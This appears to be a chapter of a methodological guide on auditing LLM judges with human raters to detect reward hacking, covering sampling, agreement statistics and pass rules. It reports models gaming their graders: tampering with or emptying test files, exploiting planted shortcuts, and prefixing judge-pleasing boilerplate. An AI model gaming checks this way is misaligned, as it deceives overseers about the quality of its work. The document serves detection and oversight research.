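Raters can compare two answers or score each one separately. Comparisons are good at revealing small differences, and they don't require raters to agree on what a 5 out of 7 means. However, they only show which answer is better, so a trained policy can win most comparisons even when most of its answers are wrong, if the starting policy was worse.

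Giving raters more specific options than "tie" can recover some of the missing information. Weng and colleagues' raters chose "tie" whenever neither answer was clearly better, so their ties (40.7%) may include pairs of good answers and pairs of bad ones. Bin Tarek and Beheshti instead let participants choose "Both" if the answers were equally good and "Neither" if both were unsatisfactory.

To calculate a false-acceptance rate, the developer has to know which answers are bad, so raters need to rate answers individually, including some that the judge rejected. Suppose they rate 200 answers. The judge accepted 160, of which 40 are bad, and rejected 40, of which 30 are bad. It accepted 40 of the 70 bad answers, so the false-acceptance rate is 57%. If the raters had seen only accepted answers, the developer would have learned that 25% of them were bad, but not how many bad answers the judge rejected.

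Stiennon and colleagues had raters choose between summaries and also score them from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, with written descriptions of what a 1, a 4 and a 7 meant. The larger trained policy's summaries received a 7 for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 20% for its supervised baseline and 23% for the human-written summaries.

In either format, raters may share one of the judge's biases, and a preference for longer outputs is the one most often suspected. The trained policies wrote longer summaries than people had. To adjust for this, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted a rater's choice between two summaries based on which policies had written them and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero gives the expected result for summaries of equal length. With this adjustment, the larger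 policy's win rate against the human-written summaries fell from roughly 70% to 65%, so length explained only a small part of its success.

The reward model favored longer summaries more than people did. In one test, raters edited summaries to improve them, and some edits also shortened them. The reward model scored the shorter, improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while a separate group of people preferred it 76.4% of the time. A developer who suspects a particular bias can record the relevant feature for every answer in the audit and make the same kind of adjustment.

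### With or without the judge's rubric

A judge that grades with a rubric can go wrong because it misapplies a criterion or because the rubric is poor. Developers can detect misapplied criteria by having human raters mark the same list as the judge. For example, if an answer about neck pain claims to include posture advice but doesn't, the judge may mark that criterion as met while a rater marks it as unmet, and the developer learns which criterion the judge misapplied.

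Human raters who follow the judge's rubric won't catch problems that the rubric leaves out. For example, an answer might meet every criterion but also recommend a harmful exercise that no criterion mentions. These raters would give it full marks, just as the judge does. Someone who rates the answer as a whole, without seeing the rubric, could mark it down for the harmful exercise.

An overall rating can show that something is wrong with an answer without showing what, and a low rating may only reflect the rater's taste. A developer can collect both overall ratings and ratings on each rubric criterion, asking for the overall rating first so that the rubric doesn't influence it. If people agree with the judge on every criterion but dislike the answer, the rubric probably needs repair. If they disagree with the judge on the criteria, the grading instructions or the judge model are more likely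 to be the problem.

Weng and colleagues' raters worked without the rubrics, using instructions that listed general qualities such as completeness, factuality and helpfulness. The audit could therefore detect both faults in the rubrics, which GPT-5 had written, and errors in applying them, but it could not distinguish between the two.

Han and colleagues show why it is not enough to ask raters only about the rewarded quality. Their reward measured only whether the text in an image matched the text the prompt asked for. One standard training method raised that score from 0.59 to 0.70, while three other automatic measures of how well images matched their prompts and how good they looked fell. One author rated images from thirty prompts, answering separate questions about text accuracy and visual quality. This is weak evidence about the methods, but someone who asked only about the text would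 have missed the decline in the other qualities.

Bin Tarek and Beheshti combined the two, which is riskier. They asked participants which answer followed the required format better and reasoned more clearly. Their reward penalized breaking that format, and the trained model's exam accuracy was 42%, against 41% for the untuned model. Participants may have mostly noticed that the model had learned the format.

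### Random samples, targeted samples and reweighting

If the developer samples at random from all the policy's answers to the audit prompts, the share that raters find bad is an unbiased estimate of the share among all those answers. But if exploits are rare, raters will spend most of their time on ordinary answers. The developer can find more exploits with a targeted sample, such as answers with top scores, suspicious phrases, or scores that rose most during training. The raw share of bad answers in such a sample overstates how common they are.

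A stratified sample combines the two approaches. The developer divides all the answers into groups, draws at random within each group, and rates more from the groups of most interest. To recover the overall rate, each group counts in proportion to its real size:

overall rate = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers × share of its rated answers that are bad)

Suppose a keyword search flags 1,000 of 10,000 answers for self-praise. Raters examine 100 flagged and 100 unflagged answers, and find 60 bad ones in the first group and 5 in the second. The raw rate is 65 out of 200, or 32.5%, but weighting each group by its share of all the answers gives 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 5%, or 10.5%. A random sample of 200 answers would have included only about 20 flagged ones, so the developer would have had around 12 bad flagged answers to study instead of 60. However, the weighted estimate is sensitive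 to each unflagged rating. One more bad answer among the unflagged would raise it by 0.9 percentage points, compared with 0.1 points for one more among the flagged.

Jiang and colleagues stratified their audit by the category the judge, GPT-5.4, had assigned to each attempt, such as tampering with tests, writing the expected outputs into the code, or solving the problem honestly. This ensured that the audit covered even uncommon categories. Agreement ranged from 88% for a group of rarer shortcuts to 100% for several other groups. They did not reweight the results, and they note that the overall agreement of 97.0% describes their sample, not the whole collection. The attempts also came from a model they had prompted to cheat, and no policy had trained against this judge, so the figure doesn't measure how accurate the judge would remain under optimisation.

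Reweighting cannot correct for a group that nobody sampled, as an earlier stage of the same project shows. To save money, the researchers first sent GPT-5.4 only attempts that passed the visible tests or changed the test file, and they left out very short solutions. They automatically labelled the rest as honest. When they later had a random sample of 1,000 unjudged attempts labelled, 104 were shortcuts. In 99 of these, the model had emptied or gutted the test file and written no solution, so the length filter had excluded them.

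The random sample also gave a good estimate of the size of the problem. There were roughly 41,000 unjudged attempts of this kind, so a rate of 99 in 1,000 would mean about 4,050 emptied test files. When the researchers then had GPT-5.4 label every attempt of that type, they found about 4,100 shortcuts. These counts come from a model, but the same lesson applies to human ratings. An audit that concentrates on suspicious answers should also include some chosen at random from the rest, because the developer's idea of what looks suspicious may be wrong.

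### Raters, time and second opinions

The raters need enough knowledge to recognise a bad answer. Ordinary readers can judge whether a story is coherent, but checking advice about numbness after a neck injury may take a physician. Weng and colleagues describe their three non-expert raters as a sanity check and say that stronger conclusions would need a larger study with experts. Crowd workers make a larger sample affordable, so one option is to have them rate general quality and reserve experts for answers whose faults a layperson would miss.

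Raters who know the subject can still misunderstand the task. In an earlier project on learning from human preferences, raters liked summaries that the researchers considered poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded by rating many summaries themselves before writing the instructions. New raters then practised on a shared set, with explanations of the researchers' choices, and the researchers kept only those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. This makes ratings more consistent, but it also teaches raters to miss the same problems the researchers miss.

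Before comparing two summaries, raters wrote down what they thought each one meant without having seen the original post. This revealed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story would have missed. The order in which raters see material can affect which faults they find. In an audit of well-presented answers, raters might similarly write down what a good answer needs before they read the policy's answer.

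Time pressure makes this kind of care harder. Stiennon and colleagues paid raters by the hour rather than by the comparison, which removed one reason to rush. Raters should have enough time to check each answer, which can take much longer than reading it. (A later section covers the evidence that raters with limited time can be fooled.) Tools can speed up checking, but they may make the ratings less independent of the judge. Jiang and colleagues' annotator used a language model to help interpret code but made every final decision personally. If such an assistant shares the judge's errors, it may lead the rater to repeat them.

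Even careful raters disagree. Stiennon and colleagues' raters agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons in the training data. Taking the majority choice of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but it triples the rating time. At five minutes per comparison, for example, three ratings of each of 200 pairs would take 50 hours. The researchers agreed with each other on only about 65% of the hardest pairs, in which both summaries came from the same trained policy, but on about 95% of comparisons they had discussed. Discussion can correct oversights, but it can also make people defer to a confident colleague, so raters should record independent verdicts before discussing disagreements. The measures of agreement in the next section use those independent verdicts.

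Someone also has to adjudicate disagreements between the raters and the judge, because the raters are not always right. In two of the nine disagreements in Jiang and colleagues' audit, the judge had wrongly reported a shortcut. In five, the model had altered the test file and the annotator did not count this as a shortcut, which is largely a question of definition. The other two were borderline. An adjudicator who doesn't know which verdict came from the judge is less likely to side with the rater by default. Adjudicating only disagreements will still miss errors that the raters and the judge share.

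If an audit runs for weeks, raters' standards may shift and make one checkpoint look better than another. To check for this, Stiennon and colleagues had raters compare summaries from their supervised baseline with human-written ones in most batches. Because the baseline was fixed, a change in how often raters preferred it would have suggested that their standards had shifted, but the rate stayed roughly constant. Rating all checkpoints in one shuffled batch avoids most of this problem.

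### Comparing the human gain with the judge's gain

The judge should score the same answers that people rated, using the judge version and instructions from training. The average reward in the training log is a poor substitute because it comes from other prompts and sometimes from other sampling settings. If people compared pairs of answers, the developer can turn the judge's scores into comparisons by counting the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the judge's choice.

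Weng and colleagues do not report their training judge's scores on the 150 pairs, so their audit cannot show how much of the judge's measured gain the human raters confirmed. Four other models each chose the trained policy in 56.7% to 62.0% of the pairs. By majority vote, these models gave the trained policy 63.3% wins and 13.3% losses, while the human raters gave it 50.7% wins and 8.7% losses.

The models chose the trained policy more often than people did, mostly because they had fewer ties. Among pairs with a clear winner, people chose the trained policy 85% of the time and the models 83%. People saw each pair once and could choose a tie directly, while each model judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a tie if its two choices conflicted. The audit is good evidence that training improved the answers, at least as non-experts see them, but it doesn't rule out that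 the training judge overstated the improvement.

A full comparison would look like this hypothetical audit of 200 pairs, each with one answer from the trained policy and one from the starting policy:

| | Raters prefer trained | Raters see a tie | Raters prefer starting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers trained | 80 | 40 | 30 | 150 |
| Judge sees a tie | 5 | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Judge prefers starting | 5 | 10 | 15 | 30 |
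| Total | 90 | 60 | 50 | 200 |

The trained policy wins 150 pairs and loses 30 in the judge's ratings, a lead of 60 percentage points. In the human ratings, it wins 90 and loses 50, a lead of 20 points. The policy has improved, but its lead in the human ratings is only a third of its lead in the judge's.

The direction of the disagreements helps explain the shortfall. In 30 pairs, the judge prefers the trained policy's answer and the raters prefer the other one, while the reverse happens in only 5. This imbalance suggests that the trained policy's answers have more of something the judge overvalues, unless the raters are biased against their style. A bias that raises both answers' scores equally would cancel out within a pair. Random errors by the judge would not favour the trained policy, and if that policy really is better, they should more often favour the other answer. The 30 disagreements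 in which the judge favours the trained policy are the ones to read first, because a feature that recurs in them is a candidate for the exploit.

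## Measuring agreement and setting a threshold

Once people and the judge have rated the same outputs, the developer must decide how much disagreement is acceptable. A common method is to summarise the ratings in one agreement statistic and compare it with a conventional cut-off. In an audit for reward hacking, this method can miss a judge that the policy has learned to exploit, because that judge may still agree with people as often as it did before training. It can also raise a false alarm about a judge that works exactly as before, because the judge may score much lower on a standard statistic only because the policy has improved.

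### Statistics for binary, ranked and numeric scores

If people and the judge each give one of two verdicts, such as good or bad, the simplest statistic is percent agreement, the share of outputs on which their verdicts match. It doesn't correct for matches that happen by chance. If people call 90% of outputs good and the judge calls a random 90% good, they will still agree on about 82%, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

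Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each gave every verdict at their actual rate but assigned the verdicts to outputs at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The random judge above has 82% agreement and a kappa of 0.

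Kappa in this form compares two raters and treats every mismatch alike. Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha allows for several raters and for missing ratings, which suits an audit in which different people rate different outputs. The developer chooses how much each kind of disagreement counts. For unordered categories, all mismatches count the same. For numeric scores, the usual weight is the squared difference, so a 1 against a 5 counts 16 times as much as a 4 against a 5. For ranked grades, the weight depends on how many ratings fall between the two grades.

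Correlation shows whether the outputs that people rate higher also get higher scores from the judge. Pearson's correlation suits numeric scores, and Spearman's uses only the rank order. A constant offset affects neither. If a judge scores every output from a trained policy one point higher than people do, the correlation is 1, even if the policy gained that extra point by exploiting the judge.

Mean absolute error, the average size of the difference between two scores, does register the offset, but it can favor a judge that scores everything near the average. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one language model repeatedly rewrote the instructions for another, the judge, which rated code from 1 to 5. The system kept whichever version produced scores closest to human scores. When the rewriting model replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder, the judge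 stopped producing usable scores, the software filled in a 3 every time, and the error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The system selected these useless instructions because a constant 3 was closer to the human average than the original judge's mix of 4s and 5s. Correlation would have exposed the problem, because a constant score cannot rise and fall with human ratings.

| Type of score | Suitable statistics | What they can miss |
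|---|---|---|
| Two verdicts | Percent agreement, Cohen's kappa | Whether the judge's errors are mostly false acceptances |
| Ranked grades | Krippendorff's alpha for ranks, Spearman's correlation | Correlation misses a judge that is uniformly too generous |
| Numeric scores | Krippendorff's alpha for numbers, Pearson's correlation, mean absolute error | Mean absolute error can favour a judge that always gives a middling score |

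### Why agreement and kappa cannot identify hacking

Suppose raters examine 200 outputs from before training and 200 from after it. The table shows two possible results. In run A, the policy has learned to exploit the judge. In run B, the policy has become very good, and the judge accepts 90% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones, as it did before training.

| | Before training | After run A | After run B |
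|---|---|---|---|
| Good, accepted | 90 | 170 | 171 |
| Good, rejected | 10 | 0 | 19 |
| Bad, accepted | 10 | 20 | 1 |
| Bad, rejected | 90 | 10 | 9 |
| Agreement | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| False-acceptance rate | 10% | 67% | 10% |
| Gain according to the judge | – | 45 points | 36 points |
| Gain according to people | – | 35 points | 45 points |

Agreement is the same in all three columns because it counts false acceptances and false rejections together, and each column has 20 errors. Before training, there are 10 of each. In run A, all 20 are false acceptances, and in run B, 19 are false rejections.

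Kappa falls by about the same amount in both runs. Before training, people call half of the outputs good and the judge accepts half, so chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.80. In run A, people call 85% good and the judge accepts 95%, so chance agreement is 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.815 and kappa is (0.9 − 0.815) ÷ (1 − 0.815) = 0.46. In run B, chance agreement is 0.824 and kappa is 0.43. Because most outputs are now good in both runs, two raters would agree more often by chance, and the same 20 errors lower kappa more. A rule requiring 85% agreement would pass both runs, and a rule requiring a kappa of 0.6 would fail both.

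The same effect appears in real ratings. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, used language models to judge whether texts described or showed reward hacking, and had two people label some of the same texts. In two categories, the judge and one annotator agreed on 14 of 15 items. Kappa was 0.86 in the category where about half of the items were positive and 0.63 in the one where only one or two were. In another category, all the labels were positive, so chance agreement was 100% and kappa was undefined.

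The false-acceptance rate does separate the two runs, and so does the gap between the judge's gain and the human gain. With yes-or-no verdicts, the gap comes directly from the counts. At any checkpoint,

judge's acceptance rate − share of good outputs = (false acceptances − false rejections) ÷ number of outputs

This difference is 0 before training, +10 points after run A and −9 points after run B. The judge therefore overstates the improvement in run A and understates it in run B. The understatement occurs because the judge rejects a tenth of good outputs, and there are more good outputs after run B than before training.

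In Run A, people confirm 35 of the 45 points, so the training helped. But the judge's bias also grew. It now accepts two-thirds of the remaining bad outputs, so the reward does little to discourage them, and further training could make them more common.

The two measures work best together because each can mislead in ways the other can reveal. The false-acceptance rate can rise without any exploitation if the policy stops making obvious mistakes. Suppose 80 of the 100 bad outputs before training are blatant errors that the judge always rejects, and the other 20 are subtle errors, half of which it accepts, so its false-acceptance rate is 10%. If training removes all the blatant errors and leaves the subtle ones, the rate rises to 50%, although the judge still accepts only ten bad outputs. If it also still accepts 90% of good outputs, its gain is 36 points and the human gain is 40, so the judge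 has not exaggerated the improvement. In another case, 20 new false acceptances and 20 new false rejections would leave no gap between the judge's gain and the human gain, but the false-acceptance rate would show that something had changed.

Wahi gives an extreme example of a gap. A model explained why contract clauses broke company policy, and a judge compared its explanations with those of human reviewers. An optimiser rewrote the model's instructions so that every explanation began with a standard passage full of terms that made the judge more likely to pass it. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model became no better at identifying faulty clauses. The optimiser changed the model's prompt rather than its parameters, but a model trained with reinforcement learning can learn the same shortcut.

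### Agreement between people as the yardstick

Even before training, a developer needs to know whether 90% agreement is good. When there is no answer key to check human ratings against, researchers measure how well independent raters agree with each other. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) points out that individual raters also disagree with the majority verdict, so a person would not score perfectly against it either. A judge with 72% agreement would match one of Stiennon and colleagues' raters at comparing summaries, but 72% would be a very poor result for checking arithmetic.

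The conventional cut-offs do not account for this difference between tasks. In 1977, the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed calling a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. They acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary. On their scale, the judge in the example drops from substantial to moderate agreement in both runs. Klaus Krippendorff recommends relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80.

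Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, argue that no universal threshold exists for accuracy or correlation with human ratings. They propose comparing the judge with individual people instead. At least three people rate the same 50 to 100 outputs, and the researcher then takes these steps:

1. Leave out one rater and measure, for each output, how well the judge matches the remaining raters and how well the omitted rater matches them.
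2. Count the outputs on which the judge does at least as well as the omitted rater, and those on which the rater does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the judge's share is higher than the rater's share minus a margin. The margin reflects the fact that human ratings cost more. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.
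4. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose three physicians rate 100 answers. The judge does at least as well as the first physician on 82 answers, and the physician does at least as well as the judge on 90. The physician's 8-point lead is within the 20-point margin for experts. With 100 answers, a lead this small would be unlikely if the true lead were 20 points or more (p is about 0.01), so the judge counts as beating this physician.

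This method requires all the raters to rate many of the same outputs, which is difficult if experts have time for only a few each. Omar and colleagues devised a version that doesn't. For each output, the researcher draws three human ratings, then replaces one at random with the judge's. The researcher calculates Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human panels and for the mixed panels, and repeats this on many random resamples of the outputs. By default, the judge may increase disagreement, which is 1 minus alpha, by no more than 10%. For example, if the all-human panels have an alpha of 0.60, the mixed panels' alpha may fall to 0.56. The judge passes if it stays within this margin in at least 95% of resamples.

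Omar and colleagues tried this on 18 models and 20 datasets, and the judge passed in 71 of 201 pairings of judge and dataset. That rose to 95 when they used each judge's best prompting method. About 100 items were often sufficient. One collection of images had known correct labels, so they could compare passing with accuracy directly. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompting method that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

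Passing the test means little when people barely agree with each other. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend an alpha of at least 0.2 before using the test. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fell below 0.2, so audits that rely on comparisons may have the same problem. If raters agree so little, auditors should improve the instructions or find more expert raters before drawing conclusions about the judge.

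These tests are good at showing whether a judge could stand in for another rater on a particular set of outputs, but they are less useful for detecting exploitation. Passing on outputs from before training doesn't show how the judge will handle what the policy later learns to write. A judge could also pass on outputs from after training despite a growing bias, because the margin doesn't distinguish false acceptances from false rejections.

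When most outputs are good, a weak judge can also pass the test, as Calderon and colleagues found in a collection of summaries. People had given the top score for consistency 89% of the time. Mistral-7B, a small model, passed the test for consistency because its scores were similarly skewed, while other models gave the top score only about 30% of the time and did much worse. Across the whole collection, Mistral's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. After successful training, a judge that accepts nearly everything could look like a typical rater for the same reason. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare ratings more weight. In an audit, the false-acceptance rate has a similar effect because it counts only the bad outputs.

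### How agreement checks hold up in practice

Developers usually measure agreement on a small sample and may then adjust the judge to improve the result. Wahi adjusted a judge of code quality until its scores exactly matched human scores on 12 of 15 directories (80%). With the same instructions, it matched human scores on only 28 of the full set of 54 repositories (51.9%). If the 15 are part of the 54, the judge matched only 16 of the other 39 (41%).

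Part of the drop may come from the labels, since engineers scored only the 15 directories and a language model adjusted to match the engineers scored the other 39. Even so, a judge's agreement on outputs that a developer has used to tune it is a poor estimate of its agreement on other outputs. If the developer uses an audit's ratings to rewrite the judge's instructions, the next audit therefore needs new outputs.

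Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, chose a judge before training and didn't tune it on the sample. They had five candidate models grade 40 answers from the untrained policy to medical questions, and compared the grades with the majority verdict of three stronger models. The model they chose had an average correlation of 0.714 with those verdicts. No people took part in this comparison, so the figure measures agreement between models.

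The average also covers five different kinds of judgement, so a developer who looks only at the average can miss a weakness in one of them. The winner's correlation ranged from 0.853 for choosing the better of two answers to 0.534 for deciding whether each part of an answer was necessary. Ryu and colleagues noticed this weakness and designed a less direct method of judging necessity for their own reward.

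Their results also show the limits of checking a judge before training. When a policy was trained with this judge and a standard rubric reward, GPT-5.4 preferred its answers to the untrained policy's in only 10.6% of comparisons. The trained policy's answers satisfied more of the rubric but were longer and contained more errors and padding. The rubrics mostly listed things to include, so even perfect agreement on the criteria would not have guaranteed better answers.

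Two model judges can agree with each other and both be wrong. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents machine-learning tasks with a planted shortcut that raised the visible score but failed on hidden data. Two models from different companies judged whether each of 1,258 attempts was reward hacking, and they agreed on 93.6% of them, with a kappa of 0.872. The researchers then collected 31 human labels, mostly for difficult cases, especially those where the two judges disagreed. After they removed unclear cases, each judge matched the human label in 19 of the remaining 25.

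This doesn't mean that the judges are only 76% accurate, since the researchers deliberately chose hard cases. But there were 23 human-labelled cases in which the judges agreed with each other, and in five of those the human label was different. A second model would not have caught these errors, if the people were right. (A later section covers how to calibrate a panel of models against human ratings.)

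In one task, the labels were random, so no honest method could beat guessing. The judges agreed on 86.4% of the attempts at this task, but kappa was only 0.52. One judge flagged 11.7% of them as hacking and the other flagged 21.0%. If both had flagged half, the same agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.73. The rarity of flags therefore explains part of the low value. The rest reflects real disagreement, which Prasad and colleagues attribute to the judges' different views of how large a gain luck could produce.

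Biddulph and Carroll's check is a better model for an audit because it includes agreement between humans as a benchmark. Two people independently labelled 120 items, using the judges' rubrics but without seeing the judges' answers. The judges agreed with them 88% of the time (kappa 0.76), slightly less often than the two people agreed with each other (93%, kappa 0.85).

Agreement varied widely across the eight categories, which had 15 items each. Kappa between the judge and one annotator ranged from 0.19 to 0.86, excluding cases where it was undefined. It was lowest for deciding whether a model's written reasoning revealed a plan to flatter trusting users. The two annotators had a kappa of only 0.33 with each other in that category, so the definition was probably hard to apply. With so few items, changing one label can also change kappa substantially.

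Biddulph and Carroll also report which way the judges erred. For one group of prompts, the judge found that 8 of 15 described the hack, while both people counted 11. So the researchers could say that their published detection rate for that group was too low, which they could not have learned from an overall kappa.

### Writing the pass rule before the audit

The developer should write the pass rule before anyone rates an output, because once the results are in, it is easy to find a statistic that looks acceptable, such as the 90% agreement in run A. The rule needs a limit on false acceptances, a limit on the gain gap, a confidence level and an action to take if the checkpoint fails. The limits below are only illustrations.

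| Limit | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts at most 20% of the trained policy's bad outputs | 67%, fail | 10%, but from only 10 bad outputs, so undecided |
| The judge's gain exceeds the human gain by at most 5 points | 10 points, fail | −9 points, pass |
| The human gain is above zero | 35 points, pass | 45 points, pass |

The judge's false-acceptance rate before training is a sensible starting point for the first limit. In the example that rate was 10%, and a limit of 20% leaves some room for the remaining bad outputs to be harder to spot. The right limit depends on how much harm a bad output can do. Wrongly approving advice about numbness after a neck injury matters more than wrongly praising a short story. Calderon and colleagues also recommend considering the consequences of mistakes when choosing a margin, and using a stricter pass mark in high-stakes fields.

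The requirement that human ratings improve catches cases that the gap alone would miss. If the judge's scores rise by 4 points and human ratings fall by 1, the gap is exactly 5 points and within the limit, but the policy has got worse.

The rule should set a confidence level, which determines how strong the evidence must be, and state who bears the burden of proof. A checkpoint should pass only if the ratings show, with 95% confidence for example, that it is within the limits. The replacement tests also work this way. Their null hypothesis is that the judge is not good enough, so a small sample makes it harder to pass. If the rule instead presumed that the checkpoint was sound until the ratings proved otherwise, a developer could pass almost anything by rating very few outputs.

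This is why run B remains undecided. One false acceptance among ten bad outputs is too little evidence to establish a rate below 20% with 95% confidence. The next section explains the calculation. The rule should specify how many more outputs people will rate in such a case and when they will stop. If they checked the result after every few ratings and stopped at the first pass, a bad checkpoint could too easily pass by luck.

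The developer should also decide in advance which checkpoint the rule applies to, how to combine several people's ratings, and whether any types of prompt have to pass separately. Separate limits can reveal a problem that an average would hide, as in Ryu and colleagues' choice of judge. But each extra category that has to pass needs enough bad outputs of its own and increases the chance that a sound run will fail by bad luck, so it is better to choose a few important ones, such as medical advice or the hardest prompts.

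The pass rule should specify what happens when a checkpoint fails. For example, the developer might stop training, withhold the checkpoint from release and have people rate earlier checkpoints until one passes. Someone should have the authority to enforce this even if the judge's scores look excellent. In the system that Wahi designed after the failures, automatic checks can reject a change that a language model has approved, but the model cannot overrule a rejection. Similarly, a checkpoint that has exceeded its limits should fail even if its judge reward or kappa is high.

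## What a sample can and cannot rule out

To apply a pass rule that requires 95% confidence, the developer has to convert the raters' findings into an upper limit on the true rate of exploitation. The calculation is simplest for a clean audit, in which raters examine a random sample of the trained policy's outputs and find no exploits. How much a clean audit rules out depends on the sample's size, how the developer drew it, and how often raters miss exploits.

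### The limit from a clean audit

Suppose a share p of the policy's outputs exploit the judge, and raters recognise every exploit they see. A randomly drawn output is clean with probability 1 − p, so n independent outputs are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean audit has only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

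If an audit of n randomly sampled outputs finds no exploits, the 95% upper limit on the exploit rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 outputs the limit is 1%, or 10,000 exploiting outputs per million. A policy that exploits the judge at that rate would still pass about one in 20 audits of this size. The 95% describes how often the method's limit holds across repeated audits. It isn't the probability that this particular policy's rate is below 1%, which also depends on how common exploitation is in similar training runs.

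The rule comes from medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported series of more than 30 operations without complications, counting one patient per operation. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) applies it to cases where a judge seemed to have flagged correct answers by mistake. Reviewers found no genuine false alarms among 25 such cases, which puts the upper limit on the rate of genuine false alarms among them at about 12%.

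Ruling out rarer exploits requires proportionally more samples. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that it takes 299 clean samples to show a rate below 1%, and 2,995 to show one below 0.1%. At five minutes per rating, the larger sample takes about 250 hours. A smaller audit can easily miss exploits this rare. If a policy exploits the judge in one output per thousand, an audit of 520 outputs has a 59% chance of finding no exploits.

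If raters do find exploits, the same reasoning gives a higher limit. In large samples it is about 4.7/n after one exploit, 6.3/n after two and 7.8/n after three. Small samples need the exact binomial calculation. In run B from the previous section, one false acceptance among ten bad outputs is compatible with a true rate as high as 39%, well above the permitted 20%, so the run remained undecided. Five among 50 would bring the limit just below 20%, but finding 50 bad outputs from a policy as good as run B's would take a sample of about 1,000.

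Comparing the failure rates of two checkpoints is harder than setting an upper limit for one. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes tests in which 2,000 samples per model typically contained no failures, before or after fine-tuning. Each clean result sets an upper limit of 0.15% on the failure rate, but the two results don't show whether fine-tuning made failures rarer. Kaur estimates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 samples from each model.

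ALE avoids this problem by deliberately making the failure more common, measuring how often it then occurs, and using the result to estimate the original rate. The failure in its experiments was a specific coding flaw that software could flag automatically. A developer who doesn't yet know what the exploit looks like wouldn't know which failure to make more common.

### Raters who miss exploits or raise false alarms

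If raters recognise only a share s of the exploits they see, they flag an output with probability p × s. A clean audit therefore limits p × s to about 3/n, and the limit on the exploit rate itself becomes:

upper limit ≈ 3/(n × s)

With 300 outputs and raters who catch half of all exploits, the limit is 2%. The developer would need 600 clean outputs to get back to 1%. (The next section covers how often raters miss exploits in practice.)

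The developer has to estimate s, the share of exploits that raters catch, for example by mixing known exploits into the audit. This estimate is uncertain. If raters catch 10 of 20 known exploits, s could plausibly be as low as 0.30, and a cautious developer would put the limit at 3.3%.

Raters also flag good outputs. In a clean audit this doesn't matter, since they flagged nothing. Otherwise, if f is the share of non-exploiting outputs that they flag, the flagged share is p × s + (1 − p) × f. Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to correct for imperfect medical tests:

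exploit rate = (flagged share − f) ÷ (s − f)

Suppose raters flag 18 of 300 outputs, or 6%. If their sensitivity s is 50% and their false-alarm rate f is 2%, the estimated exploit rate is 0.04 ÷ 0.48, or 8.3%. If f is 5%, the estimate falls to 2.2%. When exploits are rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate can change the estimate more than a large error in sensitivity.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. A rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%. Correcting for the test's errors reduced the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data could not rule out a rate close to zero. Most of the uncertainty arose because the false-alarm rate was estimated from only 32 uninfected people.

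The formula also gives a negative rate whenever raters flag a smaller share than f. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) lists this as one of the formula's two main problems, along with researchers often treating the error rates as exactly known.

A single false-alarm rate may not suit all outputs. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a study of fault detection in machinery, found that reviewers wrongly flagged 57.9% of the hardest cases in a blind test. It therefore assumes a false-alarm rate of 5% to 10% for groups of easy recordings and 15% to 30% for a group with many hard ones, and corrects each group separately. A human audit usually flags few outputs, so it is often simpler to have someone re-examine them all and remove the false alarms, which makes correcting for false alarms unnecessary.

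### Several outputs from one prompt

The calculation so far assumes independent outputs. Several answers to the same prompt are usually not independent, because an exploit that appears in one of them is likely to appear in others. The standard correction is:

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of outputs per prompt, and ρ is the correlation between outputs from the same prompt. At ρ = 0 the outputs are effectively independent, and at ρ = 1 extra outputs from a prompt add no information. Suppose an audit covers 300 outputs, ten from each of 30 prompts, and ρ is 0.5. The divisor is 5.5, so the audit is equivalent to about 55 independent outputs, and the limit after a clean result rises from 1% to about 5.5%.

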